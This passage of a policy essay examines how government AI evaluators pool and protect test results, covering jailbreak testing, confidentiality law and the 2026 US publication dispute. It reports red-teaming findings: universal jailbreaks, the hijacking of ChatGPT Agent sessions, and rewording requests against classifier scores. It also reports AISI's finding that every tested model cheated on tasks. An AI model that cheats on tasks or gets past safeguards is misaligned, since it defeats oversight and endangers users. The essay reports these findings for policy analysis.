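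AISI's practice networks were a harder test. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the calculation still uses only a small number of models, and one developer working alone would have even fewer.

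More recent tests have found worrying trends in models' behaviour as well as their abilities. In December 2026, AISI researchers reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

### Finding a developer whose safeguards lag

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, so that result alone doesn't distinguish between developers. It also measured how much work the testers had to do, which varied enormously.

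In one comparison, AISI's experts tried to make two leading models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, answer requests for help with biological misuse. Breaking the safeguards took ten minutes of expert time for the first model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for the second.

The AI Security Institute doesn't name the two models or specify whether the same company made both, although the government's press release presented the result as an improvement "between model generations". If different companies made them, the gap may partly reflect how much each company spent on safeguards. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and luck can affect how long a search like this takes. The result is good evidence that safeguards can be much stronger than they often are, but weak evidence that the whole industry improved 40-fold in six months.

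AISI's other findings suggest that how hard a model is to jailbreak depends a great deal on which company made it. Even among very recent models, some could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. AISI attributes most of this difference to how much effort each company put into its defences and which models it chose to protect. A model with good protection against biological misuse could also be much easier to break on other subjects.

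A model's intelligence is also a poor guide to the strength of its safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so a company could have one of the world's most capable models and still have some of the weakest safeguards.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AISI's testers need two hours to break a new model's safeguards. The developer may not know whether two hours is normal. If AISI tells it that several recent models took more than six hours to break, the developer learns that better protection is possible and that it has fallen behind.

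The benefit depends on whether the developer acts on the evaluator's findings. The public report from the AI Security Institute (AISI) leaves out the names of models and companies, so customers can't use it to avoid the weakest model. In October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a proposal for the whole industry. It draws on three years of testing and research, but AISI made clear that it did not want to impose requirements.

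### Telling a shared weakness from a local one

When a model fails a safety test, its developer needs to know whether the cause is its own work or the way everyone builds these models. If the weakness is limited to one product, the company may only need to repair it, but a shared weakness may need new research, and the government may have to prepare for every available model to have the same problem.

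An invented example shows how much a comparison can help. Suppose that 20% of the weaknesses testers look for are shared and 80% are local. Each developer's model has a 90% chance of failing the test if the weakness is shared and a 20% chance if it is local.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 weaknesses, 200 are shared and 800 are local. A developer that can test only its own model would see it fail on 180 of the shared weaknesses and 160 of the local ones. Shared weaknesses would therefore cause 180 of the 340 failures, or 53%, so a developer that sees its model fail can't tell with much confidence whether the weakness is shared.

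An evaluator runs the same test on models from five developers, and all five fail. The chance of this is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, if the weakness is shared, but only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if it is local. The calculation is now:

(0.2 × 0.9⁵) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.2⁵) = 0.998

The evaluator can be 99.8% sure that the weakness is shared. It can also learn a lot from models that pass:

| Models that fail, out of five | Probability that the weakness is shared |
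|---|---|
| 5 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 93% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.03% |

If only one model fails, the evaluator can tell its developer with some confidence that the problem is specific to that developer. From its own test alone, the developer would still have put the probability of that at 53%.

These figures assume that, once we know whether a weakness is shared or local, one developer's result doesn't make another's more or less likely. In practice it could, for instance if two of the five models came from the same company and inherited the same local mistake. In the extreme case where all five results are copies of one result, the evaluator is no better informed than the developer and should go back to 53%.

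A faulty test could do similar damage. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a mistake in the test makes every model fail. Five failures out of five would then make a shared weakness only about 75% likely, instead of 99.8%. This is a realistic worry, because AISI once misconfigured a hacking evaluation so that no model could solve it. Testing a sixth model in the same way wouldn't help much. The evaluator would learn more from a second test that looks for the weakness differently.

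AISI's research on cheating is a good real example. AISI counts a model as cheating if it takes a shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task, such as searching the internet for the answer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five models and all five cheated. This result looks like the top row of the table.

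But the five models that the AI Security Institute names in its account of this work came from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. If we count each company once in the invented example, the probability that the weakness is shared falls from 99.8% to about 84%, which is still high.

The details also suggest that cheating is partly common to all developers and partly specific to each, which the simple example does not allow for. Every model cheated some of the time, and other researchers had reported similar behaviour more than a year earlier. But the rate varied between models, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI concluded that the rate depended heavily on how a company had trained its model. A developer could therefore learn from the comparison that every company has the problem and that some have less of it.

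### Early warning to government

In its first-year review, the AI Security Institute wrote that its tests gave governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". It stressed that the tests were not safety certificates. Their purpose was to give officials time to prepare.

Officials have often received this information well before the public. For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, but it didn't publish the figure until May, when two more models had outpaced that estimate.

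A few months can be useful for improving defences. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on protecting their computers, works with AISI and has published advice on using AI to find weaknesses. In October 2026 Narayan reported that two government pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 software vulnerabilities across 18 departments, and said the work would expand. Narayan did not attribute the programmes to a particular AISI finding, but they are the kind of defence a government would want before stronger hacking models spread.

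Comparisons also help officials decide how seriously to take a particular model. In their joint test of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. A government that had only Kimi K3's score could not have known whether the model posed a new danger or one that other models already posed.

A warning that arrives just before release may still be too late. In its October 2026 proposal, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. An evaluator that first sees a finished model can't warn about something that happened inside the company months earlier. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's researchers also don't receive information about how the leading models are trained, so they may recognise a trend without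 being able to explain it.

### What public testers can already see

An obvious objection is that organisations outside government already compare AI models and publish the results. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, scores models on standard tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much computing power companies used to train them. METR measures how long a task the models can complete without help.

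AISI itself relies on outside groups' work. In the Trends Report, it used data from Artificial Analysis and METR to estimate how far the best open-source models were behind the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis's scores on eight sets of tasks implied a gap of four months, and METR's results implied a gap of up to eight months. When AISI studied whether larger models were more persuasive, it used Epoch AI's estimates of how much computation was used to train the closed models, because it didn't know the true figures.

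METR's results also imply that the length of software tasks that leading models can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI estimated 4.7 months for hacking tasks. The two organisations used different tasks and slightly different models, so the agreement makes both estimates more believable. It also means that someone without access to AISI's data could have learned nearly the same thing about the speed of progress.

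Seeing a model early doesn't change much. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 16% in one month. An evaluator that received each model a month before the public would have slightly more recent data, but the uncertainty in the tests is often larger than a month's growth.

The advantage is bigger when a company withholds a powerful model from the public. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, and CEPA reports that AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety. Within a week, AISI published an evaluation of the model's hacking ability. Companies that depend on public access could not have done this. But METR also had results for Mythos Preview, and including them changed its doubling time only from 4.2 months to four.

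Private access seems to matter most for testing safeguards. Outsiders can look for jailbreaks in a released model, and a developer could try a jailbreak that works on its own model against its rivals' products, which would help distinguish shared weaknesses from those specific to one developer. But both would be testing models that millions of people might already be using. An evaluator can report a weakness before release, and can sometimes test a version without safeguards, which outsiders can easily do only with open-weight models. Published safety policies, which METR compares, show what developers have promised but not how long their defences last against an expert.

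Pooled government results add little to what is already public about how released models rank and how fast AI is progressing overall. They add a lot about unreleased models and the strength of safeguards, which is also the information most useful to a competitor or an attacker. The government's advantage will grow if developers keep more of their best models private, and shrink if they give non-profits like METR the same access they give the AI Security Institute (AISI). Those non-profits would still lack a government's secret knowledge of weapons and attackers. AISI presents this knowledge as a special strength of state evaluators, but outsiders can't easily judge how much it improves the tests because AISI keeps many of the results private.

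## The developers' case for strict limits, and what the law promises them

Developers most want to keep their unreleased models' performance and their safeguards' weaknesses hidden from rivals and attackers. They share both kinds of information with evaluators, but have published almost nothing about the conditions they set for sharing it.

### What the companies hand over, and why

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with the two evaluators. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what testers could access: prototypes of its safeguards, unprotected models, details of how the safeguards are built, records of known vulnerabilities, and the specific requests its models must refuse. Testers could also see live scores from Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that check conversations for signs of a jailbreak.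 An attacker with those scores could keep rewording a request to lower its score until it got through.

OpenAI gave AISI similar material, including the written-out reasoning of the models it uses to monitor for misuse. It also switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep working. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls these "resources and conditions that real-world attackers would not have access to". OpenAI meant that criminals would find the same flaws much harder to discover, which is true only while the material stays secret.

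Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described the confidentiality terms, but both explained why they take part. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with an attack on the AI itself, CAISI could take over the agent's session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak that government testers found, because blocking only that attack would have left similar attacks possible.

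Microsoft gave a related reason when it signed up in May 2026. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the necessary national security expertise as "uniquely held" by the evaluators and the agencies they work with. None of the three companies lists comparison with its rivals among the benefits. They gain mainly from tests of their own models, and comparison adds a risk for them.

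The closest thing to a joint statement on confidentiality comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear lawsuits, regulatory penalties or a competitive disadvantage. It adds that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if taking part can also trigger a legal duty to report incidents.

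The Forum represents the companies that would benefit from strict limits, but people who want more outside scrutiny accept part of its argument. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that calls for giving auditors deep access to developers' private information, concedes that many safety and security details are "legitimately confidential".

### What a comparison could reveal about a company

In the earlier example, the unreleased models of four invented companies solved 70, 68, 45 and 40 of a hundred hacking tasks. If the third company is telling investors that its next model will match the best in the world, a leak could make it lose the investment. The investors might be better off knowing its score, but a leak would probably reach only one of them, or a competitor, rather than everyone at once.

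An evaluator can also tell roughly when a model will come out by when it arrives for testing. The executive order behind the US testing framework, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for government access up to 30 days before a developer plans to release a model to other "trusted partners". A rival that learned the launch date could bring forward its own launch or cut its prices the week before.

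A comparison of safeguards could embarrass the company with the weakest ones. That company has a good reason to hide how testers broke its safeguards, because attackers could repeat the method. It has a weaker case for hiding that they were easy to break, since customers and the public could be at risk.

Knowing the size of a lead could change how companies behave. Suppose the company that scored 70 thinks no rival is close, so it plans to spend two more months strengthening its safeguards. If it learned that another company had scored 68, it might launch straight away. If it instead learned it was eight months ahead, it might delay a useful product or charge more for it. So the public also has an interest in keeping some of these comparisons from the companies.

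A comparison could also be wrong or unfair. Anthropic gave the evaluators several early versions of its classifiers, so a table of results might compare one company's prototype with another's finished product. If that table leaked without notes on which versions the evaluator had tested, a company might have to reveal more secrets to correct the record. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test perfectly when it relies on intellectual property or infrastructure that a company can't safely share.

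A stolen ranking loses most of its value once the models are public. Details of safeguards probably stay sensitive longer, because companies reuse them. For example, the evaluators tested the same classifier system on Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1.

### Why the pool is worth more than any one file

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use any capable model, so they will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. Suppose expert testers need 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 hours to break the safeguards on five equally capable models (invented numbers). A thief who stole one company's file at random would need seven hours on average, while a thief with all five files could choose the two-hour model. The five files together might also reveal one jailbreak that works on all five models, which would remain useful until every company had fixed it.

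For a competitor, each extra file adds more comparisons than the last. Results from *n* developers can be paired in *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways, so one file allows no comparisons, two allow one, and five allow ten. This slightly overstates the gain, because some comparisons follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. But a company needs the full set to know exactly where it stands. If the company that scored 68 stole the file of the one that scored 45, it would learn that it was ahead of that rival, but not that another was two tasks ahead of it.

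A thief who broke into all five companies might still lack comparable scores, because only the evaluator has tested every model in the same way. A single break-in at the evaluator would give the thief those scores.

People can carry away the most valuable part of this knowledge without stealing any files. It is easier to remember that one company is two months behind another than to remember a jailbreak that may take pages to describe. Some of the staff AISI has hired from AI companies will presumably go back. Former officials may still owe a duty of confidence, but it would be very hard to prove that one of them had used a remembered ranking to advise a new employer on when to launch.

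### When rivals learn about each other through a third party

Under competition law, rivals are generally expected to make commercial decisions without knowing each other's secret plans. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. EU and British law have similar rules, which also cover "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination.

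Companies can break these laws by exchanging information, even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled against 18 makers of cardboard boxes who told each other their latest prices on request. Together they supplied about 90% of the boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States. In later cases, American courts have usually weighed the benefits of an exchange against the harm. They worry most when the market has few sellers and the information is recent, secret and specific to one company.

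Scores and launch dates for unreleased AI models have all of those features. If five developers met every month to exchange them, their lawyers would probably object. Exchanging jailbreaks would be much easier to defend because it helps every company protect its users.

Sending the same facts through an intermediary may not solve the problem. Lawyers call this a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, with the intermediary as the hub. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used had sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts. The EU's highest court held that a national court could presume that an agency that knew of the message and did nothing to distance itself from it had taken part in the scheme.

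A government evaluator could become a hub of this kind if it told each developer too much about the others. It would be unlikely to face a penalty itself, since US federal agencies are not liable under the Sherman Act, and EU and British competition law generally applies to businesses, not to ministries using public powers. The companies could still face questions about how they used the information.

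The danger depends on what the evaluator passes back. Telling a company that its safeguards broke sooner than most reveals little about any one rival. If the evaluator adds that the closest rival is two tasks behind and will launch in March, the company learns what it could have learned from the rival directly. Even then, a plaintiff in the US would have to show that the companies had agreed on something, and a briefing from an agency would be weak evidence of that. The legal risk to a company is therefore modest, though the effect on competition could be the same whether or not anyone broke the law.

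Under a healthcare policy that other industries widely copied, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would normally not challenge an information exchange if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed to each statistic. No company could account for more than 25% of a statistic, and the results could not reveal who had supplied what. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023. CAISI's five announced partners would have just met the minimum, but three-month-old results could already be out of date.

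The 2026 executive order directs officials to share their assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't specify whether a developer may see the assessments of its rivals' models.

### The industry's own exchange

The Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange some sensitive information without going through a government. They signed an agreement to do so in March 2025, after the Forum spent about a year working with their experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

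The members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. By the Forum's own assessment, its system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law.

The agreement also limits how members may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models for safety and security, and strengthening safeguards. If Anthropic shared a jailbreak, OpenAI could use it to test its own defences. Telling a customer that Anthropic's model was easier to break would not be a permitted use.

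This is narrower than what AISI and CAISI hold. Forum members mostly tell each other that an attack works or that a danger exists, and nobody ranks them on a common test. Still, a company that warns its rivals about a dangerous new ability also reveals how far its research has progressed. The agreement covers only six companies. xAI, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not a member. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers and is exploring how to share with governments.

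### How the law protects what banks tell supervisors

US bank supervisors work under much more detailed confidentiality rules than AI evaluators do. The Federal Reserve's 2020 definition of confidential supervisory information covers investigations and enforcement as well as routine supervision. It also includes "any information derived from or related to such information", so a comparison that Fed staff make from several banks' reports has the same protection as the reports.

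The information also stays protected after it leaves the Fed. If a bank's internal memo mentions its secret rating, that part of the memo is confidential supervisory information too. The bank may show it to its directors and staff when they need it for business purposes, and to its outside lawyers and auditors when they need it for their work. The bank may not share it with other banks, even those in the same horizontal review.

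The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request US government records, with nine exemptions. Exemption 8 covers records related to examination reports prepared or used by agencies that supervise financial institutions, whether the institution supplied the information or the examiners produced it.

If somebody suing a bank tries to get the same records through a court, the bank examination privilege lets the supervisor object. The Fed says the privilege's key purpose is to preserve candour between supervisors and banks. It mainly protects opinions and recommendations, not facts, and a judge can override it for a good enough reason.

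Even these rules don't confine the information to one use. The Fed's definition groups supervision with enforcement, so what a bank tells an examiner can later support a penalty against that bank. The Fed's list of its confidentiality policies, *Supervisory and Confidential Information (Treatment and Communication)* (2014), includes a 1992 interagency agreement on coordinating major criminal, civil and administrative cases.

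### What CAISI can promise

CAISI is not a financial supervisor, so Exemption 8 doesn't apply to it. It would have to rely mainly on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person". (A company counts as a person here.)

The Supreme Court broadened this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual shops received from the government's food stamp programme. Courts had previously required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. As LPE Project's *Public Money, Private Secrets* points out, companies and agencies can now establish confidentiality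 by agreement, but a court can still ask whether the information is commercial or financial.

The exemption protects most of what a developer supplies. For example, a document describing Anthropic's safeguards clearly came from Anthropic. Protection is less certain for a score from CAISI's own test, because CAISI produced the score.

The Fed lost a case on a similar point in 2010. The news company Bloomberg had asked for details of the Fed's emergency loans during the financial crisis, and the Fed tried to withhold them under Exemption 4. A federal appeals court ruled that the Fed had not obtained these details from the banks, because the loans did not exist until the Fed approved them. CAISI could argue that its scores reveal confidential facts about a model that the developer supplied. It could also use other exemptions, such as those for classified records and advice within government.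 It would probably find a way to keep its most sensitive results secret, but pooled results fit Exemption 4 less well than the documents developers hand over.

FOIA exemptions also allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and certain other business information they learn at work, unless the law authorises it. An employee convicted under the Act loses their job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Prosecutors rarely bring charges under the Act, and companies can't sue under it. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company can instead ask a court to review an agency's decision to release the company's information. That review helps when the agency announces a release in advance, but not when somebody leaks the information.

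Developers would get better protection if their agreements were cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), contracts under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The law governing CRADAs forbids disclosure of the partner's confidential commercial information. It also lets the laboratory protect new results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. This second provision would largely close the gap in protection for CAISI's own test scores.

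It isn't publicly clear whether the developers have such agreements, or whether the updated memoranda that Axios reported for OpenAI and Anthropic take this form. CAISI does use CRADAs for other work. In *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, NIST announced one with a non-profit that develops ways to test AI systems while keeping the model, the data or the test questions confidential. If those methods work well enough, an evaluator could avoid holding some secrets.

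### Britain and the European Union

Britain has a strong confidentiality law for financial supervision, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. It bars regulators from disclosing confidential information about a person's business without consent. The restriction also binds anyone who receives the information from them. Regulations create exceptions, known as "gateways", mainly so that regulators can help other public bodies do their work. Unlawful disclosure can lead to two years in prison.

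Section 348 covers information that regulators receive for their functions under that Act, so it doesn't protect what a developer gives AISI. Parliament has not passed a confidentiality law for AISI, so developers depend on the terms they negotiate, the general duty to respect confidences, and the rules that apply to all civil servants. A company could sue for breach of confidence, and the government could discipline or dismiss the official responsible. Official secrets law may cover results related to defence or security, and passing trade secrets to a foreign power is a serious crime in Britain and the US.

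British freedom of information law also treats an evaluator's own results differently from a company's documents. Its exemption for information given in confidence covers only what a public authority obtained from someone else. To withhold scores it produced itself, AISI might have to use the commercial interests exemption, which requires officials to weigh the harm against the public interest in disclosure. It could also use the national security exemption. A British developer's documents are therefore fairly safe from a records request, but whether its place in AISI's rankings stays private depends more on officials' judgement.

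Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They must ask only for data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs.

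The Commission has also sought access by agreement. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported that the Commission had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos by 1 June 2026. Article 78 covers information that officials obtain while carrying out their tasks under the Act, so it may not protect information obtained through a voluntary arrangement unless that arrangement counts as one of those tasks.

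| Rules | Whom they bind | What they cover | Uses they allow | Penalties | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks: Fed rules, Exemption 8 and examination privilege | The Fed, banks and others who hold the information | Non-public supervisory material and anything derived from it | Supervision, investigation and enforcement; necessary business use by the bank | Dismissal; prosecution in serious cases | Examination findings can support a case against the same bank |
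| CAISI: FOIA Exemption 4 | No one; it lets CAISI refuse a request | Confidential commercial information from a company | No limit | None | May not cover CAISI's own test scores |
| CAISI: Trade Secrets Act | Federal employees | Trade secrets and certain business information | No list of uses | Fine, up to a year in prison, loss of job | Allows any disclosure that another law authorises |
| CAISI: CRADA law, if it applies | The federal laboratory | The partner's secrets; new results for up to five years | Depends on the agreement | None specific to CRADAs | Developers' agreements may not be CRADAs |
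| UK finance: section 348 | Regulators and anyone they pass information to | Confidential information about a person's business | Disclosure with consent or through a gateway | Up to two years in prison | Does not cover AISI |
| AISI: agreements, duty of confidence and general law | AISI and its staff | Mainly information given in confidence | Depends on the agreement | Lawsuits, staff discipline | No confidentiality law of its own |
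| EU: Article 78 | The Commission, national authorities and others applying the AI Act | Information obtained under the Act | Necessary requests only; deletion after use | None in the article; staff discipline and damages claims are possible | No express ban on using the information for another official purpose |

### Secrecy is not a limit on use

Most of these rules govern who may see the information, but a developer may be just as worried about how officials will use it. Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking and tells another agency, which restricts the model's export. Because of the same result, a third agency gives a contract to another company. The developer has lost sales because of a test it volunteered for, even though no outsider has learned the result and officials may have followed every secrecy rule.

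Preventing this requires a purpose limit, a rule that information given for one purpose may not be used for another. UK AISI says its work with developers is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help companies make their systems more secure. That statement doesn't forbid other uses, and "understanding risks" could include preparing new regulations.

The order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows why developers might want a firmer promise. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, issued the order and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. This account comes from *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for records about the government's AI programmes. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. The filing's account of the order doesn't mention CAISI's tests,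 so it is not evidence that officials used those results against Anthropic. But CAISI and the bureau belong to the same department, and none of the American secrecy laws in the table would clearly stop one from passing a result to the other.

CAISI reports informally to the White House, which makes the problem harder because there may be no record of which results went to whom, or why. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also covered this reporting line.

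The Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, already works under a strict purpose limit for census data. Federal law forbids anyone in the department to use census answers for anything except the statistical purposes for which people supplied them. Similarly, in EU competition investigations, the European Commission may generally use information only for the purpose for which it collected it.

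A 2015 US law on sharing information about cyber threats may be a better model for AI, because companies share that information voluntarily. The law lists what the government may use the information for, such as defending computer systems or responding to a specific threat of death or serious harm. Officials may not use it to punish a company for otherwise lawful activity. The law also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange the information with each other for cybersecurity.

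That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The White House's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which works with AI companies, relied on the law's protections. According to Protect Democracy, a senior official admitted that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

A total ban on other uses would defeat one of the main reasons for testing. If an evaluator found that a model could help someone cause mass deaths, most people would want the government to act. A list of permitted uses with an exception for emergencies would be more sensible, though the officials who want to use the results might also decide what counts as an emergency. Requiring them to record the decision and explain it to an independent reviewer would help. But no such limit is permanent. Congress suspended the one on census data during the Second World War.

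The 2026 executive order leaves room for such limits. It makes government access to models subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements", alongside protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The public can't check whether those requirements are strict, because the administration has refused to release key documents on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. Unless its own agreement gave it a remedy, a developer that thought officials had misused its results might have little choice but to stop sending models, and after the June order it might hesitate to do even that.

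## The case for keeping pooled results secret and the case for publishing them

Keeping results secret protects developers from their rivals, but it also stops the public from learning what a government knows about the models people use. The US government largely stopped publishing CAISI's results in June 2026, and many of the public arguments on both sides come from the dispute that followed.

### The American dispute of 2026

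Before June, CAISI had published a few comparisons of Chinese and American models, including reports on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. That May, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and did not explain why, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI news site Transformer.

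On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order on testing advanced models, which gave security agencies a job similar to CAISI's. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications) and the federal cyber-defence agency had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The White House also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to these models. Developers and officials would jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that could use a model before its general release to help defend critical infrastructure.

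A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The story, which Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so a struggle over who controls testing may have played a part.

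Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt by 1 September. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had directed CAISI in its own AI Action Plan to publish such findings as appropriate.

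The halt was not total, because CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability in July.

Officials finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not release the text. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that they were already discussing the next steps. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it. By then Protect Democracy had filed a FOIA request for the document and, on 1 September, sued for it. The complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

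The government produced 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out almost everything of interest. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework itself and documents identifying the trusted partners. Cairncross's office refused on 30 October to release any of them, despite a September agreement reported by The Information. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government listed 60 pages of records: a seven-page framework, a seven-page draft of an executive order, and 46 pages of messages telling developers which partners the government had cleared for early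 access. The office argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and also relied on other FOIA exemptions. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on those arguments.

In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help run the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Cairncross had helped stop CAISI's reports, and his office had withheld the framework. If the October plan went ahead, he would also supervise some of CAISI's senior staff.

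### Reasons for secrecy

The administration has published little of its reasoning, but one of its critics, Hickok (2026), acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying the hacking test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. If the test had a hundred tasks and none involved the computers that control water treatment, a foreign intelligence service that read the list would learn that American officials weren't testing for attacks on those computers.

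The pooled results could be as useful to a spy as the test tasks. An intelligence service that can infiltrate only one AI company would want the one with the best unreleased model. Public rankings can't reliably identify that company, but the evaluator's comparison might. Criminals could also use the comparison to find the weakest safeguards.

US courts already accept a version of the argument for secrecy. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the CIA may withhold details that look harmless on their own, because a foreign intelligence service could combine them with other details to identify a source. Pooled results are even more sensitive because the evaluator has already combined the details.

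Supporters of secrecy also argue that people speak more freely in confidence. Tahyar (2019), in *Guidance, Supervisory Expectations, and the Rule of Law*, described this reasoning to a US Senate committee in testimony criticising how far bank supervisors had taken it. Examiners and bank managers need to talk candidly, and an examiner's report deliberately leans towards criticism. If everyone could read it, managers would volunteer less and examiners would soften their wording.

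This argument should carry more weight for AI than for banking, because developers take part by choice. A company with a flawed prototype gets the most help by showing it to testers early, but it has little reason to do so if the flaw will appear in a public ranking. The framework also depends on companies trusting that their information will stay confidential. Officials chose the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to Cairncross's office, and a company would probably not have submitted its list if it expected rivals to read it.

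AISI's experience suggests that developers can tolerate a fair amount of publicity. AISI publishes findings about named models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies have kept working with it. Transformer notes that the documents those companies released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. But the companies chose what to include in those documents, so this doesn't show that they would accept a ranking they had no control over.

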